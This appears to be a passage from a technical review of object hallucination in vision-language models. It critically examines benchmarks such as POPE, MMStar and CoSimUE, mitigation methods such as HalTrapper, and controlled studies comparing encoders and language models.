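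Caption length still has a strong effect on hallucination. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which models relied more on their own text and less on the image as a caption grew longer.

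One possible explanation is that errors accumulate simply because each word builds on the ones before it. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, propose instead that the context pushes the model to keep adding new things. To test this, they recorded where in a caption each hallucinated object appeared:

relative position = position of the object in the response / length of the response

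In one experiment, cropping each image to about a third of its area, which left fewer objects to describe, made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. In another, adding to the prompt two sentences that described the image and asking for other details had the same effect. Adding more sentences moved hallucinations earlier still.

They attribute this to the model running out of objects it recognizes before its answer seems complete. If a crop of the park photograph shows only the woman and the dog, the model may cover everything it can identify in one sentence. If the prompt asks for a detailed description, the model then adds something plausible, such as a frisbee.

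The cropping experiment is the better evidence. If the risk of hallucination depended only on how much the model had already written, cropping the image should not make hallucinations appear earlier. The prompt experiment is less clear because the added sentences lengthen the text before the response, so a hallucination can appear earlier in the response and still come after just as many words in total.

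Zheng and colleagues also gave models five different prompts for each image. On average, about 30% of the hallucinations were objects that appeared in only one of the five responses, and the rest appeared in at least two. Random slips that accumulate with length would probably not repeat this often, so the image and the model's learned associations must largely determine which objects it hallucinates.

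They used this regularity to build a fix called HalTrapper. It prompts the model with a question about what might lie outside the frame, and separately appends "There is also" to the model's finished caption for the model to continue. Both steps help identify objects the model is likely to hallucinate, and a form of contrastive decoding then makes those objects less probable in the final caption.

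With greedy decoding, HalTrapper lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 52.2% to 41.6%, while recall (80.3% and 80.1%) and length (100.8 and 100.0) stayed almost the same. Hallucinations can therefore be reduced without making captions shorter or less complete. On AMBER, it lowered the newer Qwen2-VL's Hal from 50.3% to 46.1%, but Cover also fell by about one point.

Length is therefore only part of the explanation, but tests still have to control for it, because a caption that stops early may end before the model runs out of objects to describe. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for length by counting hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens, and reports that its method still helps by this measure. But cutting a caption short or padding it also lowers this rate. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) combines the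 hallucination rate and recall into one score, which penalizes very short captions but doesn't show whether hallucination or recall changed.

### General abilities on MMStar

Fazli and colleagues used MMStar to test whether the methods help with anything besides hallucinated objects. The benchmark has 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 250 in each of six categories.

In fine-grained perception, only 2 of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than one percentage point. M3ID raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 27.2% to 31.6%, and CEI raised LLaVA-NeXT's from 31.6% to 32.8%. Fourteen combinations scored lower than the unchanged model, and across all 18, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. But the results are not independent, because all six methods on a model are compared with the same baseline. If the unchanged model got a few answers right by luck, all six would look worse.

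The same effect can make methods look better. On science and technology questions, the unchanged LLaVA-NeXT scored 17.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. All six methods improved on that score, but none reached 25%.

AGLA's results on LLaVA-1.5 show that some of the changes in accuracy mean little. In mathematics, accuracy rose 6.4 points, from below chance (19.6%) to about chance (26.0%), which is no evidence that the model got better at mathematics. In science and technology, it fell 10.4 points, from chance (25.2%) to 14.8%. With 250 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so bad luck is unlikely to explain 14.8%. A strong preference for certain answer letters, or answers that the scoring program couldn't read, could produce such a score without any loss of scientific knowledge.

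Averages over all six categories are more reliable, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. On the two LLaVA models, every method's average was within 1.6 points of the unchanged model's. The clearest changes were on InstructBLIP, where CEI lowered average accuracy from 32.0% to 28.3% and VCD lowered it to 28.5%. No method improved the average on more than one model. AFTER changed the average by −0.5 to +1.1 points, although Wang and colleagues had reported clear gains in general ability on MME.

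The MMStar scores don't fit Fazli and colleagues' expectation that methods that make a model more cautious would do worse on this benchmark. On InstructBLIP, VCD increased hallucination and lost 3.5 points on MMStar, while AFTER greatly reduced hallucination and gained 1.1. The MMStar results are good evidence that lower hallucination scores don't carry over to other visual tasks, but not that caution is the reason.

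## Changing the architecture instead of a component

Almost every fix described so far leaves the model's overall design unchanged. He and colleagues argue that hallucination stems from how developers design a model, and that methods such as OPERA, AGLA and the HalluSpace projection bring only local gains because they work on a fixed backbone. In their view, developers who want a reliable model should make better choices at the start, when they can still change the design.

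They sort these choices into three groups: the language model (its size, structure and training), the vision encoder and how it processes images, and how thoroughly developers train the parts together and on what data.

### Paired images in CoSimUE

He and colleagues built a benchmark called CoSimUE to link design choices to kinds of error. It pairs photographs with edited versions. For co-occurrence errors, GPT-5 read descriptions of 500 COCO photographs and named absent objects that would usually appear in such scenes. They used these objects to rewrite the descriptions to break the usual patterns, and an image generator edited the photographs to match. An edited version of the park photograph might have a suitcase in place of the dog. The correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" then changes from "yes" to "no", but a model that associates parks with dogs may still answer "yes".

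For similarity errors, they left the description unchanged and made small random changes to the image to test whether models confuse objects that look alike. Human reviewers kept 502 of 2,000 edited images. Annotators could tell these from the originals only 57.6% of the time, so obvious editing marks are probably not a large problem.

The main score is pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs

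This measure is strict because the correct answer differs between the two images, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0%, compared with 50% on ordinary accuracy. Random guessing scores 25%. The published scores imply 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs.

Another 100 questions have no answer in the image, such as the name of a car's owner. Six AI models rate how uncertain each reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the ratings add up to a score out of 100. This score rewards hedging. Under the published instructions, the judges receive only the text of the reply, without the question or the image, so a model that answered "I'm not sure" to everything would score very high. A model that correctly stated "The image does not show the owner's name" might score zero because the statement is definite. MiniGPT-4 scored 45.2 and GPT-5 scored 38.6, although MiniGPT-4's pair accuracy was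 26%, close to guessing, and GPT-5's was 73%. The six judges are also among the 16 models on the leaderboard.

### Changes to one factor

He and colleagues compared versions of the same model that differ in one respect. The table shows pair accuracy for several of these comparisons.

| Change | Model | Co-occurrence | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-resolution encoder | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% |
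| Larger language model | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Larger language model | BLIP-2 | 30.9% → 32.3% | 43.3% → 31.0% |
| Larger language model | InstructBLIP | 9.2% → 24.0% | 27.5% → 39.1% |
| Vicuna instead of LLaMA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.7% → 34.9% | 46.3% → 47.7% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.2% → 28.9% | 34.2% → 35.6% |
| Full fine-tuning after pretraining | mPLUG-Owl | 6.8% → 27.2% | 17.8% → 33.3% |

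He and colleagues conclude that higher resolution mainly reduces similarity errors. But the gains of 1.2 and 3.1 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B amount to about four and five pairs, which could easily be due to chance. The two scores for the lower-resolution encoder also don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so that test may have used different questions, or the figures may contain errors.

He and colleagues also conclude that a larger language model helps slightly with co-occurrence and has little effect otherwise. In LLaVA-1.6, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters added 1.5 points on co-occurrence and nothing on similarity. The other results range from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 15, which doesn't suggest a general rule. They don't compare the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, but their figures show that the 13-billion-parameter version scored 28.9% on co-occurrence and 35.6% on similarity, well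 below the 7-billion-parameter version's 34.9% and 47.7%. On POPEv2, the benchmark with masked objects, larger Qwen2-VL models likewise reported absent objects more often than smaller ones.

The largest improvement in the table, mPLUG-Owl's, comes from more training. Its encoder, language model and connections stayed the same. He et al. count training as part of architecture, but under a narrower definition this result isn't evidence about the effect of changing the architecture.

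Some of their other conclusions rest on even looser comparisons. GLM-4.5 had the highest pair accuracy, which they attribute to its deeper and narrower network, its larger number of attention heads and a module for locating objects. They did not vary any of these features separately, and GLM-4.5 differs from the other models in many other ways, including its training data.

### From LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6

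The strongest evidence for the argument is that moving from LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.6-7B raised pair accuracy on CoSimUE by 26.0 points for co-occurrence and 24.1 for similarity. No component-level fix has been shown to produce gains this large on the benchmark. But LLaVA-1.6 has both higher-resolution input and better instruction data, and the comparison can't separate their effects, so the data could account for much of the gain.

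The gain may also reflect a change in how readily the model says "yes". He and colleagues give the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for the 13-billion-parameter versions, which makes it possible to work out what changed. (The figures are approximate because the published scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B are not fully consistent with each other.)

| | "Yes" when correct | "Yes" when wrong | Accuracy | d′ |
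|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99% | 69% | 65% | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 98% | 32% | 83% | 2.4 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" to almost every question. If its d′ had stayed at 2.0 but it had wrongly answered "yes" only as often as LLaVA-1.6 did, its accuracy would have been about 81%. A shift towards "no" could therefore account for most of the 18-point gain, as with many component-level fixes.

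The lead also doesn't extend to long descriptions. In the retest by Fazli and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT (another name for LLaVA-1.6) wrote fuller AMBER descriptions than LLaVA-1.5, but its descriptions contained hallucinations more often.

### Why this doesn't settle the argument

He and colleagues did not run any component-level fix. They measured the difference between designs, while a fix has to be judged by the difference it makes within one design:

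design gain = score of model B − score of model A

component gain = score of model A with the fix − score of model A

The gain from a better design doesn't determine the gain from a fix. Suppose model A scores 35% and model B, which has the better design, scores 61%. A fix might raise both by 10 points, to 45% and 71%, or it might raise only A. The design gain is 26 points in both cases, but the better design makes the fix useless only in the second. Testing the argument would require all four scores, with both designs trained on the same data.

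The study therefore can't show that gains from fixing components disappear when the architecture stays the same. BRACS is direct evidence against that claim, since it reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions with little loss of recall and without changing the architecture.

A few earlier results come close to the four-score test, although the models again differ in their training data. The steering method DARES worked about equally well on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer LLaVA-NeXT, but the attention-head fix AD-HH helped far less on the newer LLaVA-1.6-34B than on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

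### One design change at a time

Better evidence about design comes from studies that change one part and retrain the model on the same data, keeping everything else the same. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair et al., 2024) did this with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, using greedy decoding throughout. The table shows accuracy on POPE.

| Change | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP encoder at 336 pixels instead of 224 | 85.8% → 86.6% |
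| SigLIP encoder at 384 pixels instead of 224 | 85.1% → 86.8% |
| Vicuna-13B instead of Vicuna-7B | 86.6% → 87.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP together instead of SigLIP alone | 86.5% → 88.3% |
| Whole image resized instead of cropped | 85.4% → 87.0% |
| Training for 1.5 epochs instead of one | 86.6% → 87.8% |
| Vision encoder trained along with the rest | 86.6% → 83.8% |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. Combining the two kinds of encoder helped most, but by less than two points. Resizing the image instead of cropping it requires no change to the network and helped almost as much, probably because cropping removes objects near the edges that POPE questions are about.

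Differences of less than a point are hard to interpret. Accuracy was 87.8% after 1.5 epochs but fell back to 87.0% after two and 86.9% after three, so ordinary variation between training runs may be as large as the benefit of a bigger language model.

Karamcheti and colleagues also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna, a version trained to follow instructions. POPE accuracy was nearly the same (86.7% and 86.6%), but they observed that models built on Vicuna were wordier and more prone to hallucinate. In a similar comparison, He and colleagues concluded the opposite after Vicuna did slightly better than LLaMA on their yes/no questions. The format may explain the difference, since wordiness matters in free descriptions but not in one-word answers.

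The LLaVA team (2024) found that enlarging the language model improved general performance more than enlarging the vision encoder did. They also found that the benefit of a better encoder depended more on image resolution and the number of image tokens than on the encoder's size. The same may not hold for hallucination.

*LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli et al., 2025) repeated this kind of comparison with newer parts, using the same training data for each model. With CLIP as the encoder, POPE scores ranged from 85.1 to 86.8 across five language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The smallest, Gemma-2-2B, scored 86.0, higher than the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 at 85.1.

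Changing the encoder made just as little difference, with POPE scores between 84.0 and 86.8. To test the effect of resolution, Cocchi and colleagues also gave the encoder enlarged copies of the image, cut into tiles. This raised the score by 0.6 to 1.0 points in three cases and lowered it by 0.7 in the fourth. Replacing the pretraining data changed the score by at most 0.8 points.

Models with similar POPE scores can still differ in how well they process images. In the 3.8-billion-parameter model, replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP2, which also used a higher resolution, raised the score on TextVQA, a benchmark about text in images, from 41.4 to 59.7, while POPE rose only from 85.5 to 86.5. POPE's questions are about common objects that are usually easy to see, and errors in its labels limit how high a score can go.

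### Combining several encoders

Some developers used more than two encoders. Cambrian-8B, a 2024 model, combines CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a ConvNeXt encoder, according to *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025). *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such combinations reduce hallucination.

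The VisionWeaver paper uses the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with Llama-3.2-3B as the language model and gives every encoder the same resolution and number of image tokens. Its own design, VisionWeaver, uses CLIP's summary of the image to set the weight of each of the other encoders. The paper tests the models on POPE and on AutoHallusion, which uses images edited to conflict with the patterns a model has learned. The POPE columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

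| Encoder | Present objects recognized | False "yes" answers | AutoHallusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.1% | 5.7% | 44.3% |
| DINOv2 | 82.6% | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 81.9% | 8.7% | 48.0% |
| EVA-02 | 86.0% | 12.1% | 47.6% |
| SAM | 85.6% | 24.4% | 45.9% |
| Vary | 87.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and SAM, added together | 84.6% | 5.5% | 47.6% |
| All six, with VisionWeaver | 83.3% | 4.3% | 48.2% |

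The choice of encoder can greatly affect hallucination. Models using SAM, which was trained to outline objects, or Vary, which was trained to read text, gave far more false "yes" answers than models using CLIP. But no encoder was best at everything. DINOv2 had the highest F1 of the single encoders on POPE and the lowest accuracy on AutoHallusion.

On POPE, models that combined encoders recognized more of the objects that were present and reported fewer that were absent than the model with CLIP alone. A shift towards "yes" or "no" can't produce both improvements, so the combined models do seem to distinguish objects better. The benefit of VisionWeaver's routing is less clear. Simply adding the vectors from four encoders gave a slightly higher F1 on POPE (89.1 against 88.8), and ConvNeXt alone came within 0.2 points of VisionWeaver on AutoHallusion.

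Changing the language model affected accuracy on AutoHallusion more than any change of encoder did. With the same CLIP encoder, replacing Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2.5-3B raised accuracy from 44.3% to 53.2%. The same replacement lowered F1 on POPE, another hallucination benchmark, from 86.8 to 85.2.

Wang and colleagues also built VHBench-10, a benchmark for comparing kinds of error, which counts an error when a model assigns a higher probability to a false caption than to a true one. The model with CLIP made fewer errors about whether objects were present, the one with DINOv2 did better on colours and actions, and the one with Vary did better on text. This supports the idea that the encoder influences which errors a model makes, even where overall scores are close.

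### Seventy encoders and three language models

The largest controlled comparison is *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026). Yang, Tang and colleagues combined 70 encoder configurations with three small language models and trained all 210 combinations with the same recipe and data. They tested each on up to 1,000 POPE questions with greedy decoding and reported F1.

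Higher resolution did not reliably help. Ten of the encoders came in more than one resolution, and each was tested with the two Qwen language models. Going from the lowest to the highest resolution raised F1 in 9 of these 20 pairings and lowered it in 11, with an average change of −0.2 points. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model, one SigLIP2 encoder scored 91.60 at 256 pixels, 91.58 at 384 and 84.91 at 512.

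The higher resolutions did give the models more visual detail. With Qwen2.5, all ten encoders scored higher on TextVQA at their highest resolution, by an average of 7.4 points. The added detail evidently helps a model read small text more than it helps it answer POPE's questions about everyday objects.

The choice of language model made a much larger difference, although all three have between 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. With the original CLIP encoder, F1 was 89.18 for Qwen2.5, 85.21 for Qwen3 and 66.59 for SmolLM2. SmolLM2's low score may not mean that it makes worse use of the image. Eight of the 210 models scored exactly 66.28, about the score from always answering "yes". One of them, which combined SmolLM2 with the SigLIP2 encoder at 512 pixels, read text in images better than nearly all the other SmolLM2 models, so it probably recognized many of the objects but had not learned to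 answer "no" when an object was absent.

A bias toward answering "yes" or "no" may also explain why F1 rises and falls irregularly with resolution. Yang and colleagues report F1 without the share of "yes" answers, so their results can't confirm this. With 1,000 questions, an F1 near 90 has a standard error of roughly one point, so sampling error is too small to explain drops of six or seven points.

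The controlled studies by Karamcheti, Cocchi, Wang, Yang and their colleagues did not count hallucinated objects in free captions, where most component-level fixes have their largest reported gains, so their results can't be used to compare architecture changes with those fixes on captions. On POPE, most of the sensible design changes in the Karamcheti and Cocchi studies raised scores by less than two points, which is not much more than the best component-level fixes gain over a greedy baseline.

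### Scores of newer models

Newer models do better on POPE than LLaVA-1.5, though accuracy alone may not show it. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports greedy decoding results for three models on the random split. The other columns are calculated from the published precision and F1.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects recognized | False "yes" answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.1% | 88% | 10.3% | 2.5 |
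| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1% | 68% | 0.2% | 3.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 94.5% | 92% | 2.5% | 3.3 |

As in the tests of AllPath, Qwen2.5-VL loses accuracy mainly by missing objects rather than inventing them. Its d′ is about as high as InternVL3's, so the two models appear to separate present from absent objects equally well and differ mainly in how readily they answer "yes". The decoding fix from *Revisit What You See* raised InternVL3's accuracy by only 0.04 points, far less than the gap between the two models. However, that gap reflects differences in data and training as well as design.

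CoSimUE includes several closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The table shows pair accuracy over both kinds of error. Its "yes" rates are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Pair accuracy | "Yes" when correct | "Yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 85.4% | 94% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77.7% | 94% | 17% |
| Grok 4 | 73.4% | 91% | 20% |
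| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 91% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 95% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 65.6% | 98% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 87% | 29% |

Each pair accuracy has a standard error of about two points. Apart from LLaVA-1.6, these models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the scores no longer describe the strongest models available. The much older LLaVA-1.6 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a generally more capable model doesn't always hallucinate less on a given test. The benchmark may be harder for GPT-5 than for the others, because GPT-5 suggested the objects for the co-occurrence edits, and the edits may exploit associations that GPT-5 has learned.

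Outsiders can't test most component-level fixes on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 because they have no access to the attention heads, hidden states or weights that these fixes change. It is equally hard to trace a closed model's score to a particular design choice, since He and colleagues could not even list these models' parameter counts. Only the developers could run both kinds of experiment on closed models, but anyone can run them on open models such as Qwen3-VL. Its 8-billion-parameter version is one of the five models in which Liu and colleagues scaled down selected sublayers.
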